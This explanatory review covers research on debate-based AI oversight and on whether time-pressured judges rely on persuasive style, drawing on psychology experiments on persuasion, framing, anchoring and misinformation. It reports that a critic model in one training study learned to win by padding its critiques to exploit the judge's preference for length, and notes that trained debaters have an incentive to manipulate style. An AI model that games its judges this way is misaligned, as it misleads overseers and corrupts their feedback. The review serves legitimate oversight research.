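# Time limits, judging effort and reliance on persuasive style

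## What are judging time, judging effort and reliance on style?

In research on the oversight of AI systems, a judge is a person or language model that reads arguments and decides which answer to a question is correct. The judge usually knows less than whoever wrote the arguments. The judge can examine the arguments and evidence, which psychologists call systematic processing, or follow a simple rule such as trusting the longer or more confident argument, which they call heuristic processing. Judges who have little time or make little effort may rely more on simple rules. Testing this takes some care because studies use "time" and "effort" to mean different things, and many never measure how much style influences judges.

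*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which one question illustrates the judge's position. It asks what showed the humbleness of Si Pond, a newly retired space pilot in a science-fiction story. One option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in an exclusive bar, the Kudos Room. The other is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The argument for the bar is that Si used to dream about such places in his spacecraft and was taken aback when a woman there recognised him. The argument for the banquet is that he cared nothing for symbols of prestige and wanted only enough money to live on. Each argument comes with three quotations from the story.

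The judge has not read the story, which is thousands of words long, and has it on screen for 90 seconds. A judge who works through the quotations may notice that Si "would have preferred something a bit more tangible" than the watch, which is not very humble, and choose the bar, the correct answer. Tone gives a judge little help here because both writers use "clear" or "clearly" in their first sentence. If just one had sounded sure, a judge who relied on tone might have chosen that writer's answer.

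### Debate, consultancy and the verdict as a reward

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Two agents state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

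Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick it. The first agent then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at every step, so a judge who reads only half of the exchange can be confident and wrong. Irving and colleagues say that the debate should not end just because the judge feels ready to decide.

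In later experiments, researchers have often assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and given both a text that the judge cannot read in full. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. When the consultant has the wrong answer, there is no opponent to bring up the evidence he leaves out, so the judge has to get it by questioning him. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards high ratings. A judge who guesses scores 50% under either protocol.

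Developers care about the judge's habits because the verdict can become a training signal, which rewards whatever sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge cast eight independent votes on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and a critic arguing against the solution received 0.25. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's output grew substantially longer, and the critic soon won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words on critiques restored the balance but left the critic less room for nuance.

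Irving and colleagues noted that human time is expensive and suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. A predictor trained on hurried verdicts would presumably learn whatever habits hurried people have. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), however, expresses the hope that debaters will point out flaws which a judge would miss through "a lack of expertise, care, or time". The phrase rightly lists care and time separately, because a judge with plenty of time can still be careless.

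### The QuALITY dataset

Most of the human debate studies take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 381 English texts. Many of the texts are old science-fiction stories, and they average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers had to read the whole text first and earned bonuses for questions that were answerable but hard to answer quickly.

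Two groups of annotators then tested the questions. Timed annotators saw the question and the options, pressed a button to reveal the text, and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared and they had 5 more seconds to choose. Untimed annotators read the whole text and answered all 20 questions on it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes by the researchers' estimate. Pang and colleagues put a question in the HARD subset if most of its five timed annotators got it wrong, provided that the untimed annotators had agreed on an answer and found the question unambiguous. Half of the dataset, 3,360 questions, qualified. When three new readers with no time limit answered a sample, their majority vote was right on 93.5% of the sampled questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones.

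This suits debate experiments well because a careful reader can answer a HARD question that a skimmer usually cannot, which gives a debater who has read the story an advantage over a judge who has not. The stories are fiction, so the judge also cannot rely on general knowledge. Michael and colleagues narrowed the HARD subset further, to questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. For each question, they kept the correct option and the wrong option that annotators most often called the best distractor.

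The 45-second results are not themselves evidence about how time pressure affects reliance on style. The timed annotators saw no arguments, so they had no persuasive style to rely on. Pang and colleagues also picked the HARD questions because timed annotators failed them, so the large gap between hurried and unhurried readers on those questions results from how the questions were selected.

### Five meanings of "time" and "effort"

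A hard time limit is the simplest thing for an experimenter to vary. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, the story and arguments disappeared after 90 seconds, and the judge then had 30 seconds to submit an answer. Such a limit creates time pressure only if judges would otherwise have taken longer.

A time limit has to be checked against the time judges choose to spend. When Parrish and colleagues showed judges the arguments, the median completion time was 57 seconds, so the typical judge left more than a third of the allowed time unused. The time judges choose is also hard to use as evidence about the effects of time, because they may linger when a question is hard or answer fast when they already see the point, and comparing slow judges with fast ones mixes these reasons together. Randomly assigning judges to a short or a long limit avoids this problem.

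A cost per extra round works differently again. The judges of Michael and colleagues could continue a debate for as long as they liked, at a price. Their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times he or she had chosen to continue. A judge who has put 80% on the correct answer breaks even on one more round if it raises that figure to about 83%. The price was in points on a leaderboard, since the judges drew hourly pay whatever they scored. No clock runs in such a design. The judge weighs the value of more information against its cost, and may get the balance wrong.

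Motivation is how hard the judge tries in the time available. Researchers usually raise it with money or with accountability, which means telling judges that they will have to justify their verdicts to someone. Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question and a further $0.40 for a correct answer, a ratio they chose to discourage guessing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, added $0.50 to a payment of $4.50 if the participant identified the culprit in a detective story. They also set a minimum viewing time for each turn of the debate, which keeps the text on the screen but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully.

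For a language-model judge, the nearest counterpart to a time limit is the reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning text the model may generate before giving its verdict. Kenton and colleagues mention another team that, in their view, artificially weakened its debaters by capping their reasoning at 768 tokens, and an experimenter can cap a judge in the same way. The analogy with a hurried person is loose, because a model with a small budget has fewer written steps to work with but doesn't worry about a deadline or work for pay. A reasoning budget also differs from total computation. The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues collected per solution took eight times as much computation as one vote, but no single vote was based on longer reasoning.

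### Measuring reliance on style

A style cue is a feature of presentation, such as length, confidence, fluency or claimed authority, that can change while correctness stays fixed. Suppose a judge must choose between answers A and B, and an experimenter can polish the argument for either one without altering its content. Then

reliance on style = P(judge chooses A when A is polished) − P(judge chooses A when B is polished)

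The score ranges from zero for a judge who ignores polish to 100 points for one who always follows it. The arguments have the same content in both conditions, so any difference in the judge's choices comes from the polish.

Changing an answer's style without changing its content is difficult. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests language-model judges, prompts another model to make the changes. One prompt asks the model to refine word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow while leaving every claim, number and conclusion unchanged. A second prompt asks for about 50% more text, using redundant phrasing and restatements. The paper lengthens only the worse answer of each pair, so this test covers one half of the comparison in the formula. It polishes both answers to keep their balance of style, so it cannot show which way polishing only one would shift the judge's choice.

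Liu and colleagues ran the published experiment with human judges that comes closest to the formula. They generated debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an anchoring device (an early piece of information that affects how judges interpret what follows). The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, each judging one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points. Their statistic is half of the difference defined above, so it corresponds to a reliance of about 17 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 to 28. The figure deserves some caution because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models, and because their longer version added a supporting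 reason, which is content as well as style. They also did not vary how much time judges had.

A judge's reliance on style can change without their accuracy changing, and vice versa. In the invented cases below, A is always the correct answer, and A and B are polished equally often. Accuracy is therefore the average of two percentages, how often the judge picks A when A is polished and how often when B is polished, and reliance is the difference between them.

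| Judge | Correct when A is polished | Correct when B is polished | Accuracy | Reliance on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Judge 1, hurried | 65% | 45% | 55% | 20 points |
| Judge 1, guessing on half the questions | 65% | 55% | 60% | 10 points |
| Judge 1, following polish more | 85% | 55% | 70% | 30 points |

Judges 1 and 2 are equally accurate, but an AI system would learn to polish its answers only if it were trained to please Judge 1. The hurried Judge 1 is 15 points less accurate and exactly as susceptible to style as before. If hurrying makes Judge 1 guess at random on half the questions, both accuracy and reliance on style fall, because random guesses don't depend on how an answer is written. In the last row, Judge 1 relies more on style, but accuracy doesn't change because polish helps the right answer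 as often as it hurts it.

Accuracy alone does not show whether judges rely more on style under time pressure, since it can fall without any increase in reliance and hold steady despite one. But accuracy does limit how large reliance can be. In this design, a judge who is right 95% of the time can have a reliance of at most 10 points, while one who is right 55% of the time could have a reliance of up to 90.

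Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 people whether news headlines were true, and gave about half of them only 6 seconds per headline. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. The limit reduced people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but their general tendency to answer "false" showed no credible change. That tendency doesn't depend on what a headline looks like, so it is not reliance on style. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown whether the ability or the tendency had changed.

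## Why would too little time make a judge lean on style?

The expectation that hurried judges rely on style comes mostly from two theories of persuasion that social psychologists developed around 1980. Research on how people choose between gambles also describes how their choices change when they have less time. All of this work gives stronger reasons to expect simpler judging under time pressure than to expect that style, in particular, will replace content.

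### Processing until confident enough

The terms systematic and heuristic processing come from the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), she treated the choice between them as a trade-off between effort and reliability. A rule such as "people generally agree with people they like" takes little effort to apply, but it sometimes leads people to accept a conclusion they would have rejected after studying the arguments, or to reject one they would have accepted. We would therefore expect people to study the arguments when a mistaken opinion would matter to them, and to use the rule when it would not.

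In her first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave six arguments or two for a proposal such as a switch to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the same topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the man's likability made no significant difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic moved 2.6 points on a 15-point scale when he was likable and 1.2 when he was not, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because expecting to discuss the topic did not significantly change the effect of likability (interaction p = 0.25) or of the number of arguments (interaction p = 0.24). A second experiment, with 80 students, compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with one from a likable speaker and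 did find a significant interaction. Both experiments varied how much the topic mattered to the students, but neither varied how much time they had.

In the theory, time is part of a person's ability to examine a message. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, trace this idea to earlier research that compared written messages with audio and video. Readers can go back over a difficult sentence but listeners usually can't, so listeners might rely more on features of the speaker.

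The mature theory, the heuristic-systematic model, has two principles. Under the least effort principle, people prefer the way of judging that takes less effort, other things being equal. Under the sufficiency principle, they keep working until they reach the level of confidence they want, called the sufficiency threshold. Suppose a judge wants to be 80% sure of her verdict, and noticing which debater sounds like an expert makes her 65% sure. She reads the arguments to close the gap. Higher stakes would raise her threshold, and a debate without an obvious expert would lower her starting point, so either would make her read more. A deadline stops her before she has closed the gap, without changing her threshold or starting point. Her verdict then rests on the expert's manner and whatever she has managed to read.

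The same principle implies that style can lead a judge to stop reading before time runs out. If a fluent, assured argument immediately makes her 80% confident, she has no reason to go on. The typical judge in Parrish and colleagues' study stopped well before the time limit, which fits this explanation, though a judge paid per question has other reasons to be quick.

Several of the model's cues are style cues. Chaiken and Ledgerwood list "argument length equals argument strength" among the common rules, and Chaiken's *Heuristic Model of Persuasion* includes surface and structural characteristics among the cues on which people may base agreement. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite an experiment in which people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments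 than with one containing three. They add that people often notice the quality of arguments only when they assess the content carefully. The main reason to expect hurried judges to lean on style is that recognizing a bad argument takes time, while its length is visible at a glance.

### Ability and motivation

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments and relate them to what they already know, a process called elaboration. On the peripheral route, a cue such as an attractive or expert source changes their minds without this scrutiny. The two routes are the ends of a continuum. A person's place on it depends on motivation and ability, and the central route requires both.

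Petty and Cacioppo's diagram of their model lists personal relevance and personal responsibility under motivation, and distraction, prior knowledge and the comprehensibility of the message under ability. It doesn't mention deadlines, but a deadline belongs with distraction, since either can keep a reader who is trying hard from thinking the message through. Petty and Cacioppo say that a person with high motivation but low ability will process as much as possible and may have to rely on shortcuts for the rest.

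They compare a person using the peripheral route to a student who either doesn't care about an exam or doesn't know the material. The student reads every question, then answers using rules such as "a" seldom being correct. Both causes lead to the same behaviour but need different remedies. A prize might get the indifferent student to think about the questions, but on exam day it wouldn't help a student who doesn't know the material. Likewise, a bonus for correct verdicts should help a careless judge more than a judge whose text disappears after 90 seconds.

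The peripheral route also covers more than rules of thumb. A cue can work through feeling alone, as when a pleasant picture makes people like the product beside it. So well-written prose could sway a judge who doesn't believe, even tacitly, that good writers are more often right. This is one reason not to equate the peripheral route with heuristic processing, and Wood and colleagues report that Chaiken herself argued against doing so.

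According to the model's sixth postulate, peripheral cues become "relatively more important determinants of persuasion" as motivation or ability falls. A cue can become relatively more important even when its own effect has not changed.

### Speeding up, filtering and changing strategy

A separate line of research treats people's choice of decision method as a sensible response to limited time. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) began with a computer simulation of ten methods for choosing among options that differ on several attributes. The most thorough method multiplies each attribute's value by its importance, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. A simpler method, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, discards every option below a cutoff, and repeats this with the next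 attribute until one option is left.

Payne and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 was a random choice and 1 was the thorough method with unlimited time. To simulate severe time pressure, they limited each method to 50 elementary operations, such as reading or comparing two values. The thorough method needed 28 operations for the smallest problems and 400 for the largest, so it often reached the limit before finishing. In one class of problems, its score fell from 1 to about 0.2, while the score for elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. With so few operations, a little information about every option was more useful than full information about some of them.

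Sixteen students then chose among gambles on a screen where each payoff and probability was hidden in a box until the student pointed at it. With a 15-second limit, the students looked at each item for 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67, opened about 17 boxes instead of 35, and spent slightly more of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%). They also moved a little towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time, as elimination by aspects requires, although the main measure of this shift narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). In a second experiment, ten students with a 25-second limit clearly sped up, but there was only marginal evidence that they filtered information and no sign that they adopted a new strategy.

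Payne and colleagues suggested from this comparison that people first work faster, then concentrate on a subset of the information, and change strategy only when the pressure becomes extreme. This order is a hypothesis from two small groups, since neither experiment took the same people from a loose limit to a tight one. The broader claim that time pressure changes people's strategies has more support. Pachur (2022) cites several studies in which time pressure made people rely more on methods that don't let a strength on one attribute offset a weakness on another. People don't always adapt well, however. The experiments in *When time is money* put people under opportunity-cost time pressure, where delay is costly, and those whose goal was accuracy earned less than those whose goal was to save effort.

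If the sequence holds for judges, a mild time limit might only make them read faster. The effect of filtering is harder to predict. The gamblers concentrated on the most important information, and a judge who thinks quotations matter most might skip the rhetoric to read them, which would make her rely less on style. Gambles have no style, so these experiments can't show whether filtering makes judges rely on it more or less. To conclude that hurried judges lean on style because they simplify, one must also assume that style is what they find most informative or easiest to take in.

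### Two routes to the same outcome

A deadline could make a judge rely more on style in two ways. The judge may give up on the arguments and side with whoever sounds more confident. Or the judge may weigh everything as before but take in less of the argument, so style makes up a larger share of what decides the verdict even though its weight hasn't changed.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the loss of content can do by itself. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, and positive values to more than 50%. Let r be the fraction of the content that the judge absorbs, and let the pull of style be 0.5:

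log-odds of a correct choice = 2r + 0.5 if the right answer has the better style

log-odds of a correct choice = 2r − 0.5 if the wrong answer has the better style

A judge who absorbs everything (r = 1) has log-odds of being right of 2.5 when style favours the right answer and 1.5 when it favours the wrong one. She is therefore right 92% or 82% of the time, a gap of about 11 points. A hurried judge who absorbs a fifth of the content (r = 0.2) has log-odds of 0.9 or −0.1, so he is right 71% or 48% of the time, a gap of about 24 points. His reliance on style, measured by this gap, is more than double hers, although he uses the same strategy and gives style the same weight. This happens because the same change in log-odds shifts the probability more when a judge is undecided than when a judge is nearly certain.

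In the last row below, the hurried judge also partly changes rules, doubling the weight of style from 0.5 to 1. As before, each answer has the better style equally often.

| Judge | Correct when the right answer has the better style | Correct when the wrong answer has the better style | Accuracy | Reliance on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 92% | 82% | 87% | 11 points |
| Hurried, loses content | 71% | 48% | 59% | 24 points |
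| Hurried, loses content and changes rules | 80% | 35% | 58% | 45 points |

The two hurried judges are almost equally accurate, but one relies on style much more than the other. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the judge being human, but it would take experiments to find out whether language models behave this way.

The model also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the effects of style and content add up. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) describes an experiment with strong, weak and ambiguous messages from sources of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined people's attitudes. When it seemed important and the message was unambiguous, the arguments alone did. The title suggests that a cue may also bias how people read the arguments. A judge impressed by a debater's manner might read the debater's weak quotations charitably,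 so style would change how the judge assessed the content as well as influencing the verdict directly.

### Telling the routes apart

One way to tell the two judges apart is to convert the percentages back to log-odds. The difference between the two conditions stays at 1 for the judge who only loses content, as it does for the unhurried judge, but rises to 2 for the judge who also changes rules. In real groups, averaging over people who differ, or who sometimes guess, shrinks the difference and can hide a change of rules.

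A cleaner test would compare hurried judges who have the full arguments with unhurried judges who have incomplete ones. Researchers could cut content from the incomplete versions until both groups were equally accurate. If a deadline only reduces how much content judges take in, both groups should rely on style equally. If the hurried judges relied on it more, that would suggest the deadline changes the rules they use to decide.

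Researchers could also make people feel hurried without giving them less time. In *Ubiquitous Working*, Burmeister, Moskaliuk and Cress (2018) told some students to hurry and set an egg-timer ticking, but gave everyone the same amount of time. The hurried students felt more pressure. The study tested whether virtual surroundings (an office or a garden) affect decisions and concentration, and the pressure did not change that effect. Because the researchers varied the surroundings and not the style of an argument, their result is little evidence about judges, but their method would suit a study of judges. If the ticking alone made judges rely more on style while they absorbed as much of the content as before, the increase could not be explained by missed content.

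In all these designs, it would help to measure directly what judges take in. Chaiken asked her students to write down the arguments they had read. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, those who recalled more arguments changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.26), but the correlation was only 0.06 among the other students. A similar check on hurried judges could show whether they still use the content they remember.

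The remedy would depend on the reason. A judge who takes in too little of the content needs more time or shorter arguments, but one who switches to a different rule for deciding might still follow tone even when the argument is short.

### Reasons to doubt the prediction

The prediction assumes that judges pick up style faster than content. Length is visible at once, but a confident tone or fluent phrasing takes some reading to notice, and a claim to authority may not appear until the third paragraph. A judge who reads a fifth of the text may get only a fifth of such a cue. In that case, the pull of style in the model falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and accuracy is 62% or 57%, depending on which side has the better style. Reliance drops from 11 points to about 5. Experiments that vary length could therefore give the opposite result to experiments that vary tone, and both results would be consistent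 with the theory.

Time pressure might also just add random error. Payne and colleagues mention random choice as an extreme response to a deadline, and guessing lowers reliance on style, as in the earlier example of Judge 1. If the judge who loses content also guessed on half the questions, his reliance would fall from 24 points to about 12, almost the same as the unhurried judge's. A study could therefore find no change in reliance because losing content raised it and guessing lowered it by the same amount.

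Relying on style can make a hurried judge more accurate. If the better-written answer were correct 62% of the time, a judge who absorbs a fifth of the content would be right on about 62% of questions by giving style a weight of 0.5, and on 60% by ignoring it. When style is unrelated to correctness, the same weight lowers his accuracy by less than one point. If somebody can ensure that the wrong answer always has the better style, his accuracy falls to 48%. The harm from relying on style therefore depends heavily on who controls it, and a debater trained to win has a strong incentive to try to control it.

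A more basic difficulty is that the theories can accommodate too many results. In her 1980 experiments, Chaiken treated the number of arguments as content, which is expected to sway careful readers. She and Ledgerwood later treated it as a cue, expected to sway careless ones. Petty and Cacioppo allow the same feature to be an argument for one person and a cue for another. In their example, a cigarette advertisement shows riders in the mountains and lists twenty reasons to buy. The riders are relevant information for teenage smokers who care about their image, while the number of reasons is a cue for teenagers who don't smoke. A researcher could therefore call length a cue if hurried judges favoured longer arguments and content if they did not. Petty and Cacioppo propose methods for checking which role a feature plays, but researchers have to do this before they have the result. One way to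 fix the role of length in advance is to pad an argument with restatements, which add words but no reasons.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) question the assumption, common to both persuasion models, that people can be persuaded in two qualitatively different ways. On a single-route view, a quotation and a confident tone are both evidence, but one may take more effort to use than the other. Hurried judges would then rely on whatever is easy to use, including content if someone made it easy enough. An experimenter could test this by putting the decisive quotation in large type at the top of the page and burying the debater's credentials in a long paragraph. If judges under a deadline followed the quotation, this would suggest that they lean on style in ordinary debates more because of how the arguments are laid out than because of a separate mode of thought.

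## What do psychology experiments find when people must judge quickly?

A time limit usually makes people's judgments less accurate, but it doesn't strengthen every bias. In separate experiments, hurried people relied more than unhurried people on an option's wording, about as much on an arbitrary number, and slightly less on whether a headline felt familiar. Most of these experiments use material that people can read in a few seconds, so they show more about the effects of having too little time to think than too little time to read.

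### First impressions

Some early experiments tested whether hurried people ignore information that arrives late. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) proposed that people who need a quick answer become less aware of other plausible answers and of evidence against the one they already have. They called this epistemic freezing and predicted that it would make people rely more on the first things they learn about someone (a primacy effect), on ethnic stereotypes, and on a number they have just considered (anchoring).

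Kruglanski and Freund ran three experiments with a total of 200 high-school students and 144 female teacher trainees. They varied time pressure and how much participants feared that someone would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong. They expected this fear to reduce all three biases. They also expected time pressure to matter more when the fear was high, presumably because people who don't mind being wrong settle on an answer early anyway.

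*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three further experiments on first impressions, one of which varied time pressure. All three strongly confirmed the predictions, and the paper presents them as agreeing with the 1983 findings. This suggests that a hurried debate judge might favour whoever speaks first. Speaking order, like polish, can change while the correct answer stays the same. However, both papers are about impressions and quick inferences, whereas in a debate the second speaker can attack what the first one said.

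### The same option in different words

Measuring reliance on style requires presenting the same content in two ways, as experiments on framing do. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the experimenter describes an outcome as a loss instead of a gain. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave students an amount such as 60 yuan and had them choose between a sure outcome and a gamble with a 25% chance of keeping all the money and a 75% chance of losing it. The sure outcome read "Keep 15 yuan" on some trials and the equivalent "Lose 45 yuan" on others. Each student made 144 choices with a 1-second limit and 144 without a limit. No real money depended on the choices.

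Without the time limit, the 26 students in the analysis gambled on 36% of the trials worded as gains and 49% of those worded as losses, a gap of 13 percentage points. With the limit, they gambled on 11% and 85%, a gap of 74 points.

When Gong and colleagues divide the unhurried trials by which side of the screen showed the sure option, the averages are about 35% and 63%. This 28-point gap doesn't match the 13 points they report elsewhere. The two conditions also differed in more than time. Unhurried students were told to consider carefully and maximise their payoff, and they saw their points after every choice. Hurried students were told to respond as quickly as possible, and they saw feedback only when they were late. Some of the increase may therefore come from differences in what the students were trying to do.

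An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. Without a time limit, they fixated on the gamble more often than on the sure option (5.7 times per trial against 4.1). With the limit, they made about half as many fixations in total and looked at the sure option slightly more often than at the gamble (2.7 against 2.3). Only the sure option's wording changed, so the hurried students gave a larger share of their attention to the part of the screen that contained the frame. Here, filtering could make people rely more on presentation. The looking times are harder to accept, because they add up to about 1.1 seconds per trial under a 1-second limit.

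In a second experiment, with 24 students in the analysis, one option appeared half a second before the other. The time limit did not significantly increase the framing effect (p = 0.10), but it changed the effect of order. Hurried students gambled on 54% of trials when the gamble came first and 41% when the sure option did. Without the limit, the figures were 46% and 50%. The advantage of coming first was clearest when the sure option was worded as a loss. This resembles the primacy effect that Kruglanski and Freund predicted. It may also have a simpler cause, since students saw the first option for an extra half second, which is a long time in such a fast decision.

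Earlier research on the question is divided. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure weakened framing effects. They also cite a meta-analysis of four decades of research on time pressure and risk, in which results varied substantially with the task and the framing.

### Anchors

According to a common explanation of anchoring, people start from a number they have just seen (the anchor) and adjust it in steps until the result seems plausible. With less time, they should take fewer steps and end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. None found that less time strengthened anchoring.

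In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Before each estimate, they read a hint that the true length was below a high anchor (twice the true length) or above a low anchor (half the true length). About half had two minutes for a list of 30 rivers, and the others had no time limit. On the six rivers used in the analysis, high anchors raised estimates by an average of 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it. The difference was small and not significant (d = 0.09, measured in standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.38).

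This study was a weak test, though, because the time limit seems to have made people answer fewer questions without making them answer much faster. The hurried group took a median of 124 seconds, and most of them got through only 12 to 17 rivers, at roughly 7 to 10 seconds each. The unhurried group took a median of 266 seconds, and nearly all of them finished the list, at about 9 seconds per river.

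Two of the other studies were inconclusive because their new response formats did not produce ordinary anchoring. In one, people marked distances between cities on a line and overshot, so high anchors led to lower estimates. The best evidence against the prediction is therefore the fourth study, which used classic anchoring questions with a time limit on each. Anchors influenced the estimates, but time did not affect how strongly. Röseler and colleagues also review five earlier publications, whose results were mixed. One found more anchoring under time pressure when people inferred the feelings of characters in stories, and another found no change when consumers judged prices.

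### Discrimination and response bias

Many experiments on hurried judgment ask people whether statements are true. If time pressure leads people to believe more false statements, they may have become worse at telling true from false, or they may simply say "true" more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false statements that the person calls true:

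discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = ½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive bias means the person leans towards answering "true", though textbooks often reverse the sign. In the invented cases below, each person judges equal numbers of true and false headlines.

| Person | Calls true headlines true | Calls false headlines true | Accuracy | Discrimination | Response bias |
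|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Hurried, discriminates less | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hurried, says "true" more readily | 97% | 57% | 70% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hurried, believes more false headlines only | 80% | 30% | 75% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The second and third people are equally accurate, but the second has become somewhat worse at telling the headlines apart, while the third has only become more credulous. The last person has changed in both ways.

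The experiment by Sultan and colleagues, in which accuracy fell by about three points, resembles the second case. Each participant judged 16 true and 16 false headlines and earned £0.05 for each correct answer. Estimated discrimination was 1.44 without a time limit and 1.17 with one. Response bias was −0.39 and −0.34 respectively, so both groups leaned towards "false", and the difference could easily be zero. The 6-second limit was mild, since the median response in a pilot study without a limit had taken 6.9 seconds.

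Two other studies found a pattern more like the last row. Sultan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) in which people judged headlines within 7 seconds while doing a second task that took up some of their attention. They could then revise their answers with no time limit and no second task. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer of the false headlines. They did not believe more of the true ones. People in another condition, who judged the headlines once, without either constraint, were also more accurate than the hurried ones. This held whether or not the headlines suited participants' politics. The second task makes it hard to say how much of the difference was due to time.

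*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* reports a study in which people rated real-world news headlines on their smartphones as they went about their day. When they had only seven seconds to read a headline, they rated false news as more accurate than they did without a limit, but their ratings of true news did not change. They gave false news more ratings of "somewhat likely" and "extremely likely", so they were not just choosing the neutral answer when they ran out of time.

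In all the studies, hurried people were worse at judging headlines, but the results differ on whether hurry also makes people more credulous. Hurried people might believe false news because it is written attractively, or because they have no time to remember a fact that contradicts it. The studies don't show which, because none of them changed a headline's style while keeping its claim the same.

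### Familiarity and ease

Researchers can also use signal detection to measure reliance on a particular cue, by comparing response bias for statements with and without it. Sultan and colleagues did this for familiarity by asking participants whether they had seen or heard about each headline before. People were far more willing to believe the headlines they recognised. Without a time limit, familiarity shifted response bias towards "true" by 1.50. Under time pressure, the shift was 0.17 smaller (interval 0.05 to 0.29).

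The estimates imply that an unhurried person would call a headline of middling plausibility true about 35% of the time if it was unfamiliar and 87% if it was familiar. For a hurried person, the figures would be about 37% and 84%. Familiarity, which had by far the strongest effect of any cue in the experiment, thus mattered slightly less when people had to hurry. People were also more likely to believe headlines that favoured their own party, and the estimated effect of the time limit on this tendency was 0.00, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08.

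Familiarity isn't quite a style cue, but it is related to fluency, because people tend to treat information that is easy to process as true. Participants reported familiarity themselves, so the headlines they recognised may have differed from the others in other ways. Sultan and colleagues suggest that time pressure may have interfered with the feeling of ease that familiarity brings. They contrast their result with experiments by Pachur and Hertwig, where recognising a city's name had more influence under time pressure. People recognise a name almost instantly, whereas a headline may need a few seconds to seem familiar. The headlines in Sultan and colleagues' study also showed their source, which hurried people could have used as a shortcut, but the analysis did not include this.

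A feeling of ease can also come from a person's own thinking. If people quickly find two reasons why a claim might be true, they may take that ease as a sign that it is true, but if they struggle to find six, they might doubt it. Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, tested this idea with ambiguous news headlines. In their first experiment, 128 students wrote either two or six reasons for or against each of six headlines, then rated its credibility on a 9-point scale. The number of reasons had no significant effect on the ratings, but whether students argued for or against the headlines did. Those who argued for them rated them 4.92, compared with 3.65 for those who argued against.

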